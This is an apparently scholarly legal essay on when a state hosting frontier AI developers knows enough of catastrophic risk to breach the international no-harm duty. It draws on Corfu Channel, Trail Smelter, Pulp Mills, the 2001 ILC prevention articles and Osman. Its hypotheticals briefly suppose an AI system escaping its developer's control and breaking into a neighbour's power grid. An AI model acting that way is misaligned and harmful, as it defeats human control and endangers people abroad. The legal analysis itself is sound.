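# When a state knows enough about AI risk to be bound by the no-harm rule

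## The no-harm duty and the Corfu Channel case

The no-harm rule is the duty of every state not to let activities under its jurisdiction or control cause significant harm to other states. It is part of customary international law, whose rules arise from practices that states follow widely and consistently because they believe the law requires them. Unlike treaties, which bind only the states that join them and mostly allow members to leave, customary rules bind states generally, with a narrow exception for a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming.

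Arbitrators laid much of the groundwork for the no-harm duty in the first half of the twentieth century. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, starts with the Island of Palmas award of 1928, which tied a duty of reasonable care to sovereignty over territory. The Trail Smelter case concerned fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter onto farmland in the United States. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes significant injury in another state.

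The no-harm duty sets a standard of due diligence, which means a state must make reasonable efforts to prevent harm but does not guarantee that none will occur. Suppose a chemical plant in a border town leaks into a shared river. To win its case, the state downstream must show not only the damage but also that the government upstream failed to do something a reasonably careful government would have done, such as licensing the plant, inspecting it or ordering repairs. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, said that states must "employ all means reasonably available to them", according to a University of Auckland analysis. The judges called the standard "stringent" for the climate.

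The legal nature of due diligence is unsettled. UNIDIR lists three views of it: a principle of international law, an obligation in its own right, or a standard of conduct that attaches to some other duty. If it is only a standard, an injured state must first identify a duty that the other state owed it, and it is unclear whether the no-harm rule applies beyond the environment. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, the New Zealand barrister Penelope Ridings asked whether the Court has allowed for a general duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or has kept due diligence tied to particular obligations. The International Law Commission's *Due diligence in international law* (2025) records that the Commission, a UN body of jurists who clarify and develop the law, took up the subject that year and put Ridings in charge of it. Most harm from an AI system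 would not be environmental, so a claim over AI would raise the question of how far the no-harm duty extends.

Private people and companies cause much of the harm that crosses borders. Under the no-harm rule, a state is responsible for its own failure to act on such harm, not for the company's act. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice interpreted states' obligations as covering the acts of non-state actors "within their jurisdiction or effective control" as well as states' own acts. Attribution, the body of rules that decides whose acts count as the state's, therefore matters little for deciding who did the damage, but it matters a good deal for deciding whose knowledge counts as the state's.

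The no-harm duty has to include a knowledge requirement, because a state cannot make reasonable efforts against a danger it did not know about and could not have known about. Without that requirement, a state would answer for everything on its soil, even a fraud that a stranger runs from a rented flat, and the duty to make an effort would become a guarantee to the rest of the world against harm. UNIDIR accordingly names two conditions for due diligence, that the state has power over the source of the risk and that it is aware of the risk or anticipates it.

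Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge from constructive knowledge. Actual knowledge is what a claimant can show that the state's organs knew, for instance from a coastguard's log or a report that a minister initialled. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a state as knowing because it ought to have known it. A ministry that never opened a report lacks actual knowledge of its contents but may well have constructive knowledge of them.

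For AI, the duty falls on the host state, meaning the state on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, a developer builds or runs a frontier AI system. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The gravest danger at issue is catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that an AI system causes mass death or damage of comparable scale through misuse or loss of control. The United States is the most important host state. Whether it already knows enough to be in breach if it does too little depends on what counts as knowledge under the no-harm rule. The analysis starts with the Corfu Channel judgment, which concerned naval mines.

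### The mines off Saranda

On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed north from the port of Corfu through Albanian territorial waters in the strait between the Greek island and Albania. The Royal Navy had swept the route for mines in October 1944, checked it again early in 1945, and found nothing. Outside the Bay of Saranda the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. A second destroyer, *Volage*, took her in tow and struck another. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured, and *Dissenting opinion by Judge Azevedo* (Azevedo, 1949) has the same figures. The International Court of Justice's unofficial summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, lists 45 dead. Three weeks later British minesweepers returned against Albania's express wishes and cut 22 moored mines of the German GY type.

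Albania had already insisted that foreign ships needed its permission to pass through the strait, and in May 1946 one of its shore batteries had fired towards two British cruisers. Britain sent the October squadron partly to see whether Albania had changed its attitude. After the explosions, Britain went to the UN Security Council, which recommended that the two states take the dispute to the new court in The Hague. They agreed to ask the court whether Albania was responsible for the explosions and the deaths.

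The facts and law below come from the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). The Court first had to connect the explosions of 22 October with the minefield, because Albania suggested that somebody had laid the mines after that date. Court-appointed naval experts from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands concluded that the damage must have come from moored contact mines with a charge of roughly 600 pounds, the same type that minesweepers later cut from the minefield. Albania's theory required that two such mines had survived earlier sweeps, that they lay close together where two ships happened to hit them, and that someone then laid a new minefield in the same place. The Court found this too improbable to accept.

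Britain gave the Court several grounds for holding Albania responsible. The gravest allegation was that Albania had laid the mines. Failing that, Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, or that Albania must have known about them, whoever laid them. Britain asked for £875,000 in damages. Albania replied that Britain had not proved any of these allegations.

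The Court spent little time on the suggestion that Albania had laid the mines itself. Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats, and Britain produced no evidence for the charge. The Court spent longer on the theory that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's connivance. The main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer named Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers at the port of Sibenik around 18 October. He had not seen anyone lay them in Albanian waters, and for that part he relied on what others had told him. The Court sent two experts to Sibenik to check his account but found the evidence insufficient, because a charge of "such exceptional gravity" required a greater degree of certainty. It also declined to infer collusion from the treaty of friendship that Albania and Yugoslavia had signed that July. The Court did not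 establish who laid the mines, and Britain's case now depended entirely on what Albania had known.

### From territory to knowledge

The International Court of Justice held that the "mere fact" of a state's control over its territory and waters does not show that the state necessarily knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, or that it knew who committed it. Control by itself does not create even a provisional case against the state or shift the burden of proof, so Britain still had to prove that Albania knew.

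The Court held, however, that other states may ask a state in Albania's position to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and that the state cannot evade the request by replying only that it knows nothing about the act or who committed it. "Up to a certain point", it may have to give particulars of how it used the means of information and inquiry at its disposal. This duty to explain does not require the state to prove its innocence.

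Control did affect the kind of proof that Britain could use. A state that controls its territory exclusively also controls the witnesses and the paperwork, so the victim often cannot get direct proof. The Court therefore allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Such evidence carries special weight when a series of linked facts leads logically to a single conclusion. But the Court did not lower the required degree of certainty. Inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt", wording associated with criminal trials.

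The same judgment shows why an injured state may need this help. Britain defended its November minesweeping partly as a way to secure the mines as evidence before the culprits or the Albanian authorities could remove them. The Court rejected the defence and held unanimously that the operation had violated Albanian sovereignty, although it accepted Albania's failures after the explosions as extenuating circumstances. A state therefore may not enter its neighbour's territory to collect proof, and it cannot count on getting proof by request either. When the Court asked Britain for the squadron's sailing orders, Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. A government accused over AI would very likely keep evidence of what it knew in classified files, and on this precedent its refusal to disclose them would not prove much.

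Two sets of facts persuaded the majority that Albania had known, the first being its behaviour before and after the explosions. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait since at least May 1946. Its delegate said so in the Security Council, its government demanded prior permission for passage in diplomatic notes, and its forces fired on ships. Both sides agreed that the minefield was recent, so it had been laid during this period of vigilance, and the Court found Albania's plea of ignorance "somewhat improbable" from the outset. After the sweep, Albania sent the UN Secretary-General two telegrams protesting at the British ships but not at the mines, although an unauthorised minefield would have been a far more serious violation of its sovereignty. It also published no notice of the danger and held no inquiry, whereas Greece appointed a commission of inquiry at once. The majority thought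 this was how a government would behave if it knew about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

The other set of facts concerned what a person on the Albanian shore could have seen. The experts reckoned that the minelayers needed between two and two and a half hours in those waters to lay two careful rows of mines. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the coast, and high ground overlooked the bay and the strait. The Court did not find the experts' first report conclusive and sent them to Saranda to run a test. On a moonless evening in January 1949, they watched from St George's Monastery as a low, blacked-out motor vessel 27 metres long passed by. They heard its engine at 1,800 metres and could still see it at about 1,900. They reported it as "indisputable" that coastguards would have noticed the minelaying if a normal watch was kept at three named points, the lookouts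 had binoculars, and the weather was normal. Albania had acknowledged posts at two of those points, Cape Kiephali and the monastery. Nobody proved that there was a post at the third, Denta Point. The Court therefore relied on the experts' finding that the other two posts would have seen the minelayers, whose approach from either direction was visible from Cape Kiephali.

The Court concluded from Albania's behaviour and the sightlines that nobody could have laid the minefield "without the knowledge of the Albanian Government". This was a finding of actual knowledge, reached by inference. The judges said that Albania's existing lookouts must have seen the minelaying, not that Albania should have posted better ones.

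### The duty to warn, and the word "knowingly"

Albania was responsible because it failed to act on what it knew, not simply because it knew. Its own counsel had conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had learned of the mines in time to warn shipping. The International Court of Justice based the duty to warn on three grounds: elementary considerations of humanity, free communication by sea, and each state's duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that violate the rights of other states. It did not rely on the Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines, which applies in wartime.

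The French text of the judgment, which is the authoritative one, has no equivalent of "knowingly", as a footnote in a syllabus on due diligence published by the United Nations notes. It refers only to the obligation "de ne pas laisser utiliser son territoire" (not to let one's territory be used). Someone arguing for a looser knowledge requirement could cite this omission, but it would help them little, because the rest of the reasoning requires knowledge anyway. The Court spent several pages proving that Albania knew of the mines, described its obligations as resulting from that knowledge, and held that the duty to notify depended on Albania's having learned of the mines early enough.

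The last obstacle to holding Albania responsible was that nobody knew when the mines had been laid. The Court assumed the date most favourable to Albania, the night before the explosions. On that assumption, Albania might not have been able to notify the shipping of all states in time. But a lookout reported the British squadron at about 13:00, and *Saumarez* struck a mine shortly before 15:00. Albania had almost two hours to warn the four ships and made no attempt to do so. The Court held it responsible by eleven votes to five, and a later judgment set the compensation at £843,947.

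### The judges who were not convinced

The majority's case was weakest on the weather. The experts' certainty depended on normal conditions, and without a date for the minelaying nobody could tell what the conditions had been. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha* (1949) notes that October weather in the area is mostly abnormal, and that the experts' scientific certainty held only if every one of its conditions was met. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* (1949) criticises the night test. The observers were expecting the boat and knew when it had left Saranda, yet on a calm, clear night they first saw it at 670 to 800 metres, whereas the mine nearest to the monastery lay 2,000 metres away. Judge Zoričić added, in a short declaration printed with the judgment, that a lookout who saw ships go by would not necessarily have understood that they were about to lay mines.

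The majority could reply that it never relied on sightlines alone, and that an operation lasting two hours or more, close inshore and in view of a suspicious garrison, is hard to miss in most weather. That makes knowledge very likely, but the dissenters had the stronger argument on whether it removes all reasonable doubt. Krylov wrote that one cannot condemn a state "on the basis of probabilities" and that responsibility requires "clear and indisputable" facts. Badawi Pasha thought that circumstantial evidence usually yields no more than a high degree of probability, because the judge is tempted to let imagination fill the gaps. He would have accepted such evidence only where any other explanation was wholly astonishing.

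*Dissenting opinion by Judge ad hoc Ečer* (Ečer, 1949) starts from the presumption that states obey the law. Ečer, whom Albania had nominated because it had no judge of its own on the bench, held that an inference must be the only rational conclusion, and that if two conclusions are possible, the accused state gets the benefit of the doubt. This is close to the majority's phrase about facts that lead to a single conclusion. The judges disagreed much less about the test than about whether Britain had met it.

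Badawi Pasha also objected that Britain had used largely the same facts to argue both connivance and knowledge. Since the Court found those facts too weak to prove connivance, he reasoned, they could not prove knowledge either. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a state can know about an act without conniving in it, just as a householder who watches a burglar at work next door knows about the burglary without being part of it. Connivance implies knowledge, so knowledge is always at least as probable, and the same facts may prove it beyond doubt while leaving connivance in doubt. Badawi Pasha anticipated this reply. He argued that if Albania was not part of the plot, it could have known only if somebody on the coast saw the minelayers, and that this called for something close to physical proof. Britain's own counsel had admitted in his closing speech that the coastal authorities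 might have seen and heard nothing.

The dissenters also distrusted the evidence drawn from Albania's conduct. Badawi Pasha observed that an innocent person under accusation may behave awkwardly or protest too much, and that a government's acts are even harder to interpret because they result from compromise and sometimes from foreign advice. Krylov thought it unfair to build a case on the diplomatic errors of a new government without experience or legal experts. Ečer disputed the facts. He wrote that, on the evidence before the Court, Albania first learned that the sweep had found a minefield from a British note of 9 December, which would explain why its November telegrams did not mention mines. The majority had treated Albania as fully aware when it sent those telegrams. If Ečer was right, one of the more damaging inferences in the judgment has no basis.

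Britain never argued that Albania was liable for not looking hard enough, and its counsel formally accepted that without knowledge there was no responsibility. Some judges considered the argument anyway. Krylov thought it contradictory that the majority held Albania to have been exceptionally vigilant while some of his colleagues wanted to hold it responsible for a lack of vigilance. He insisted on fault, denied that the location of an act could establish fault by itself, and found no culpable negligence in the coastal watch of a small country with limited resources. Badawi Pasha rejected any general duty to watch one's coasts. He added that if some such duty existed, its extent would depend on the state's means, not on its claims about its own vigilance. Both judges refused to import liability for risk alone from domestic law.

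Alvarez voted with the majority, but *Separate opinion by Judge Alvarez* (1949) goes much further than the Court. It treats every state as having known, or as having had a duty to know, of harmful acts in any part of its territory where it has local authorities, and it requires a state that pleads ignorance to prove it. This conflicts with the Court's statement that control does not shift the burden of proof, so his view is not the law of the case. Under Alvarez's rule, a host state with officials in place to oversee AI developers would have to prove that it did not know of a danger, whereas under the Court's rule the injured state must prove that it did.

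### Five questions for host states

The Corfu Channel case was in some ways simpler than a case about AI would be, and a claimant relying on it against a host state would have to settle five issues.

In the Corfu Channel case, Albania knew of a particular minefield in a particular channel, and nobody had any right to put it there. A frontier AI model is a lawful product whose catastrophic use may never happen. Some later versions of the no-harm rule require knowledge only of a risk, so whether a state knows enough about AI to be bound depends largely on whether those versions apply.

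The Court found that Albania actually knew of the minelaying. It used the words "ought to have known" only to say that a state's control of its territory does not by itself establish such knowledge, and it never said what would. In later cases, judges have declined to infer knowledge from evidence that the claimant state thought ample.

In the Corfu Channel case, the Court reasoned from two lookout posts to the knowledge of "the Albanian Government" without examining how information would have passed from one to the other. That was easy enough when the lookouts were soldiers who reported to a coastal commander. But the people who first notice that an AI model can do something dangerous usually work for a private company, which may or may not tell the state.

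To prove that a state knew about an AI risk, a claimant would have developers' published test results, warnings from experts and officials, and the record of the 2026 AI agent incidents, instead of the sightlines and telegrams used in Corfu Channel. Much of this evidence is public, which is an advantage over what Britain had. But while experts still disagree about what it means, it is hard to meet a standard of proof that leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

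It is hard to fix the date from which a state knew enough about AI risk to be bound. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice could work backwards from an explosion and find two hours in which Albania should have acted. Knowledge of AI risk has built up over years, with no single moment of discovery. The Court met a similar difficulty with greenhouse gases. In its climate opinion, it remarked that the date at which obligations arise may depend on when scientific understanding of the causes and effects became sufficient, and it left the dates for individual states to a future case.

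## Must a state know of a particular danger, or only of a risk?

The Corfu Channel case concerned a definite danger, a minefield. If the no-harm rule always required such definite knowledge, a host state could wait to act until an AI system had started to do damage abroad. The Trail Smelter award, the Pulp Mills judgment and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention are the main authorities for an earlier duty, which begins when a state knows, or ought to know, that an activity on its territory carries a risk of significant harm.

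The difference between knowing of a particular danger and knowing of a risk is easily exaggerated. Albania did not have to know that *Saumarez* or any other ship would hit a mine. It was enough that it knew of the mines, and mines in a shipping lane are a risk. The real disagreement among the authorities is over how concrete the source of harm must be before the duty begins, and whether something unlawful must already have happened.

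### Trail Smelter: damage first, precautions afterwards

The 1941 award in the *Trail Smelter Arbitration* is the oldest of the authorities on risk and the least helpful to a claimant. It bars a state from letting its territory be used to injure a neighbour only if the case is "of serious consequence" and the injury is "established by clear and ...". The tribunal took that standard of proof from the United States Supreme Court, which had refused New York's request to stop New Jersey's sewage plans because equally reliable experts disagreed about whether the water would turn foul.

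In the Trail Smelter arbitration, nobody disputed that Canada knew about the damage. The treaty that set up the arbitration recorded that the smelter's fumes "have been causing damage" in Washington State, and Canada had agreed to pay $350,000 for earlier harm. The tribunal therefore had no reason to ask how much a state must know.

Support for a duty based on risk comes from the last part of the award. The tribunal found that the United States had not proved any injury between October 1937 and October 1940, but it still imposed permanent controls on the smelter because it thought that "damage may occur in the future" without them. The controls were based on a pattern that two technical consultants had spent more than two years studying. In the growing season the gas tended to sink to the ground at about nine or ten in the morning, so the smelter cut its emissions in the hours before. Nobody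 had to predict on which mornings the gas would do damage or whose crops it would harm.

The precedent is limited because the treaty had expressly asked the tribunal what measures the smelter should adopt, and the smelter had already done damage since 1932. The award therefore supports precautions against repeating a proven harm, whereas an AI catastrophe has never happened. A Swiss case that the tribunal discussed is closer to AI risk, because danger alone was enough there to justify precautions, though not a ban. The canton of Soleure obtained an order against a shooting range in neighbouring Argovia because the range endangered its territory. The Swiss court let the shooting resume when Argovia planned improvements, and it thought Soleure went too far in demanding that all danger be removed.

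### Pulp Mills: a duty that starts before the damage

The International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) helps a claimant more, because that dispute began before either mill was running. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina, one in October 2003 and the other in February 2005, without first informing the joint river commission that the two countries had created by treaty. The Court held that this omission broke the treaty. Uruguay had thus breached a preventive duty, even though the Court also held that Argentina had not shown that the one mill operating by the time of the judgment had polluted the river.

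That duty came from the treaty, so it does not bind states in general. Two other passages concern customary law. In paragraph 101 the Court traced the principle of prevention to the due diligence that a state owes on its own territory, and it quoted the Corfu Channel sentence, including the word "knowingly". It then concluded, without mentioning knowledge, that a state must "use all the means at its disposal" to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. Due diligence presupposes knowledge, so it is more natural to think that the judges kept the knowledge requirement, rather than dropping it, but changed what the state has to know about. The passage concerns industrial activities that might do harm, not hostile acts already committed.

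In paragraph 204 the Court said that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment where there is "a risk that the proposed industrial activity ..." across a border, in particular on a shared resource. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, reads this as a requirement of customary law for activities that could harm a neighbour. The threshold is low, since the Court wrote of a *risk* that the activity *may* do harm. The requirement also cannot depend on knowledge of the particular harm, because the assessment is meant to find out what the harm might be.

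Uruguay accepted that it had to make an assessment but argued that this did not have to cover "remote or purely speculative risks". The Court neither adopted nor rejected the phrase. It left the content of the assessment to each state, which must consider the size of the project and its likely effects. A host state could still argue that an AI catastrophe is remote or speculative, and the judgment does not directly address that argument. The Court also held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof, so Argentina still had to prove what it alleged.

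### How the International Law Commission defines risk

The fullest account of what counts as a risk is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles were written for lawful activities, so they suit frontier AI better than a case about mines does. They cover harm to people, property or the environment, which is broader than the environmental damage at issue in *Pulp Mills*.

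The articles are not a treaty, so a claimant can use them only as evidence of what customary law requires. Pemmaraju (2023), the special rapporteur who guided the text through its last years, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly took note of the articles. The International Law Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists "None" under treaties based on the draft.

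Article 2(a) defines the risk of causing significant transboundary harm as a range, from "a high probability of causing significant transboundary harm" to "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Under paragraph 2 of the commentary on the article, the threshold is "the combined effect of the probability of occurrence of an accident" and the size of the injury. The Commission wanted a threshold high enough that states would not owe duties "in respect of virtually any activity", so paragraph 3 excludes activities with a very low probability of causing harm that is significant but not disastrous.

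Invented figures show how this works. Nobody has measured the chances or the damage in the table.

| Activity (all figures invented) | Chance of the harm in a year | Damage abroad if it happens | Chance multiplied by damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory that often leaks into a shared river | 1 in 2 | $20 million | $10 million |
| Small fuel depot near a border | 1 in 10,000 | $20 million | $2,000 |
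| Frontier model, worried estimate | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |
| Frontier model, sceptical estimate | 1 in 1 million | $1 trillion | $1 million |

The articles cover the factory because harm is likely, but not the depot, where harm is both improbable and modest. On the worried estimate, the frontier model is as unlikely to do harm as the depot, but the articles cover it because the harm would be disastrous. A government that decided it need do nothing because the probability is only one in ten thousand would be ignoring the severity of the harm, which is also part of the definition.

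The sceptical estimate is harder to classify. Its product is a tenth of the factory's and 500 times the depot's, and the Commission set no cut-off. It also did not say that probability and harm should be multiplied, though that is the simplest way to read "combined effect". It excluded a *very* low probability of significant harm but did not say whether a very low probability of disastrous harm is also excluded. A claimant could exploit this gap by positing a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it gives a large product.

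The Commission's objective test limits this problem. Under paragraph 14 of the commentary on article 1, risk means an appreciation of possible harm "which a properly informed observer had or ought to have had". That observer must have some reason to think the harm possible, and a made-up number does not provide one. If no properly informed observer could have been aware of the danger when the activity took place, the activity involved no risk in the legal sense, even if it later caused a disaster. The test can also count against a state, because an activity may involve a risk even if the people who ran it underestimated the danger or never thought of it.

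The observer decides whether there was a risk. The Commission addresses the state's own knowledge separately, in paragraph 18 of the commentary on article 3. The state "must know or should have known that the given activity" carries a risk of significant harm, and the degree of harm must be foreseeable. The phrase "given activity" matters for AI because it requires the state to know something about a particular kind of conduct on its territory, but not when, where or how the accident will happen.

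The Commission had earlier considered requiring less knowledge. Pemmaraju describes a 1989 proposal by his predecessor, Julio Barbosa, made after gas from a plant controlled by an American company had poisoned people in the Indian city of Bhopal. Barbosa's draft would have bound a state if it "knew or had means of knowing" that a risky activity was under way on its territory. Read literally, this knowledge requirement covered the activity but not necessarily the risk. Barbosa later proposed to presume that knowledge unless evidence showed otherwise. Many developing countries objected because they often could not tell what a foreign company's plant might do. The final articles contain no such presumption.

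### Accidents and misuse

Even a well-known risk falls outside the articles unless the harm comes through the activity's "physical consequences". The Commission added these words to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies. Under paragraph 17 of the commentary on article 1, the harm must result from a physical quality of the activity. For a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk that the weapons will explode by accident but not the risk that somebody will use them, because stockpiling does not by its nature lead to war.

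An AI system that escapes its developer's control and damages equipment abroad resembles the accidental explosion, although a defending state would reply that the harm flowed from code, not from any physical quality of the data centre. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen resembles the army that fires the stockpiled weapons. A June 2001 draft of the same commentary by the International Law Commission (2001) said that the harm must not flow "from an intervening policy decision". The final text omits those words, which makes a claim slightly easier to argue, but it keeps the stockpile example.

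Misuse therefore fits the Corfu Channel case better than it fits the articles, since that case also began with a deliberate act. A claimant complaining of misuse can rely on that judgment but has to show more definite knowledge. A claimant complaining of an accident can rely on the looser test of risk, if a court accepts that software has physical consequences.

### Osman: a real and immediate risk to life

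European human-rights law has a test that also covers what the authorities "knew or ought to have known", but it limits the duty to a much narrower kind of danger. The test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. The United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher, Paget-Lewis, became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and took the boy's name as his own. The school raised its concerns with the police at five meetings in the spring of 1987, and vandals attacked the family's home through the summer and autumn. The family said the police had also heard of three threats to commit murder, one of them to "do a sort of Hungerford", a reference to a recent massacre in an English town. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet, who survived, and killed the boy's father, Ali.

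The Court held that the police have a duty to act against "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual" or individuals. Britain had argued that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count, but the judges rejected this as too rigid. They also wanted to avoid "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the police, who have limited resources, cannot predict what people will do, and must respect the rights of suspects. They were not persuaded that the police had been on notice of such a risk. A psychiatrist had examined Paget-Lewis three times and found no mental illness, nothing tied him to the vandalism, and the threats did not clearly point to the Osmans.

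This test is looser than the finding against Albania in that the authorities are responsible for what they ought to have known as well as what they did know. But it covers a far narrower range of dangers than the Commission's definition. A catastrophe that might kill people anywhere, at some unknown time, falls outside it because it threatens no identified individual and is not immediate. Unlike under article 2(a), the size of the disaster cannot make up for a low probability. The reasons for these limits do not apply well to AI. The judges were deciding when the police must act against a person who had not yet committed a violent crime, and a low threshold would have threatened the liberty of many harmless people. Requiring a company to test a model before release does not raise that problem.

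Samantha Besson's *Due Diligence in International Law* (2023) explains another difference. Human-rights duties arise only where the state has effective control over the victim, whereas environmental duties require control only over the source of the harm. She criticises authors and UN bodies that try to blur this distinction. On her view, people abroad could rarely rely on Osman against a host state.

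Besson also notes that international lawyers often describe the minimum risk that triggers due diligence as "real" and "immediate", and that each area of law adjusts these words. A defending state might quote her to argue that the Osman standard applies to the no-harm rule. That argument conflicts with the Commission's text, which covers low-probability disasters, because these are, almost by definition, not immediate.

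### One danger at four levels of detail

Suppose an AI system could break into the control systems of a neighbouring country's power grid and black out a region. The table shows four versions of what the host state's government might learn about this danger, and which tests each version meets.

| What the government knows | A particular act or danger (Corfu Channel) | A real and immediate risk to life (Osman) | A risk from a given activity (2001 articles) |
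|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI could be catastrophic." | No | No | No |
| "Models of the kind that companies here are training can break into power grids." | No | No | Yes, unless the chance is negligible |
| "This model, in this data centre, broke into a replica of the neighbour's grid during a test." | Probably not | No | Yes |
| "This model, in this data centre, has broken into the neighbour's grid and is shutting it down." | Yes | Probably, but people abroad could rarely invoke it | Yes |

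The warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic fails every test. It does not identify an activity, because "advanced AI" covers systems that sort mail and systems that write attack software. It also omits how the harm would happen and how likely it is, so nobody could combine the probability of harm with its magnitude.

The warning about a type of model provides the missing information: an activity on the state's territory, a way for it to cause harm, and the rough scale of that harm. The government does not need to know which company's model will cause it. The Commission gave a close parallel in paragraph 15 of the commentary on article 1. New scientific knowledge might reveal an inherent weakness in a structure or material, and the articles might then apply to an activity that everyone had thought safe. If an engineer shows the government that a certain kind of dam can collapse, the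 government knows of a risk at every dam of that kind.

The test result for one model is the hardest case to classify under Corfu Channel. A claimant would compare the model to the mines, since the government knows what it is, where it is and what it can do. But the mines were unlawful before any ship hit one, whereas a model that breaks into a replica has violated nobody's rights, and its developer might keep it contained permanently. That difference does not matter under the 2001 articles, because they concern lawful activities.

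Only a report of an actual attack clearly meets the standard that the Court applied to Albania. By then the government can do little more than shut the system down and warn its neighbour, and the software may do its damage before the government can do either.

### Is general alarm knowledge of a danger?

A host state's lawyers would dispute the step from the broad warning to the warning about a type of model. Experts have feared catastrophe from many technologies, and many of those fears came to nothing. If such fears counted as knowledge, every government would be on notice of every disaster anyone had predicted. The authorities on risk give this argument some support. The Commission did not want the duties to cover virtually any activity, and the tribunal in Trail Smelter required clear and convincing evidence. The European Court of Human Rights said in Osman that "not every claimed risk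 to life" creates a duty to act.

The lawyers could add that a minister who reads that AI might lead to catastrophe does not learn which company to inspect or which system to restrict, so it is hard to say what reasonable effort would have been.

A duty to prevent harm is pointless if it begins only when the specific danger appears. The Commission placed prevention in the phase before harm might occur, partly because compensation often cannot restore what an accident has destroyed. This reason is stronger for larger accidents. Licences, inspections and impact assessments all have to come before anyone knows of a particular failure. In Pulp Mills the Court required the assessment before the project went ahead, which would make no sense if the state first had to know what the mill would do to the river. The state does not need scientific certainty either. Paragraph 14 of the commentary on article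 3 contemplates measures "by way of abundant caution" against serious or irreversible damage, within the limits of the state's capabilities.

The reply shows that a state can be bound without knowing of the particular attack, model or victim, but it does not show that general alarm is enough. Under the 2001 articles, a state is bound only if it knows, or should have known, that a *given activity* carries a risk. A warning meets that condition if it connects something companies are doing on the state's territory with a recognisable way of harming people abroad. Such a warning can come from people who are alarmed, because what counts is its content.

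The Commission made the required care proportional to the hazard, and what a government can reasonably do depends on what it knows. If it knows that a type of model can attack power grids, it can require developers to test for that ability and report the results. If it knows that one model has done so in a test, it can order the company to disconnect that model from the internet. A government that has heard only that AI could be catastrophic has no particular system to restrict, and it does not break the duty of prevention merely by failing to restrict one. A stronger complaint against it would be that it never asked the people giving the warning what they meant.

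## What a state ought to have known, and how hard it must look

A government that never asks experts what they mean by "catastrophe" may have no actual knowledge of the danger. A claimant can still rely on constructive knowledge, which it can show from the information that was available and the steps a careful government would have taken to get it. The claimant does not need minutes or intelligence files showing what ministers knew. This would help in an AI case, where such files are likely to be secret.

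The difficult question is how much a reasonable state looks for. A government that has to look for very little can protect itself by staying ignorant, but one that has to look for everything is responsible for whatever happens on its territory, a result the Court rejected in Corfu Channel. The Court's later Tehran embassy judgment concerns a government that plainly knew what was happening, and its Nicaragua judgment concerns one that may well not have known.

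### Tehran and Nicaragua

On 4 November 1979 militants overran the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), the International Court of Justice declined to treat the attack itself as Iran's act. Ayatollah Khomeini had called on students three days earlier to expand their attacks against the United States, but the judges thought it went too far to read a general declaration as authority to seize the building. The Court held Iran responsible for its own inaction. No police officer, soldier or official intervened, although the embassy called repeatedly for help. The Court concluded that the authorities "were fully aware" of their duty to protect the embassy and, because of those calls, of the urgent need to act, and that they had the means to act but did not.

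Since Iran actually knew, the Court had no need to ask what it ought to have known. The Court's use of Iran's record matters more for AI. In February 1979, after a similar attack, the government had sent Revolutionary Guards and a deputy prime minister, who quickly freed the ambassador. On 1 November police had protected the embassy from a large crowd. And a day after the authorities let militants take the American consulates in Tabriz and Shiraz, they promptly removed militants from the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah. The judges treated this record as evidence of what Iran could have done, and inferred that its failure to protect the embassy "was due to more than mere negligence or lack of appropriate means". The judgment is less helpful on how much a state must do, because treaties put a "special duty" on states to protect embassies, and no comparable treaty covers AI.

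Six years later, in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), the International Court of Justice dealt with a government whose knowledge was much harder to establish. The United States defended its use of force against Nicaragua partly as help for El Salvador, whose rebels, it alleged, were getting arms from Nicaragua. The judges accepted that arms had reached the rebels through Nicaraguan territory until early 1981, partly because Nicaragua had promptly closed one airstrip after American complaints, which suggested that the airstrip had been used for smuggling arms. But the evidence did not satisfy them that the government was responsible for the traffic. They repeated the Corfu Channel passage on territorial control and thought it realistic that smuggling on a limited scale could go on "unbeknown to the territorial government".

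The Court reasoned partly by comparing Nicaragua with other states. Honduras, El Salvador and the United States all wanted to stop the arms, and the United States had extensive equipment for tracking air, sea and land traffic. MacMichael, a former CIA employee, testified that American intelligence detected no arms moving from Nicaragua to El Salvador during his time at the agency, from March 1981 to April 1983. The Court held that if those three states together could not stop the flow, it would be unreasonable to demand more diligence of Nicaragua, a poor country whose foreign minister described 530 kilometres of mountain and jungle along the Honduran border alone. The United States had also refused in 1981 to share the kind of detailed information that had earlier allowed Nicaragua to act, saying that disclosure would endanger its sources.

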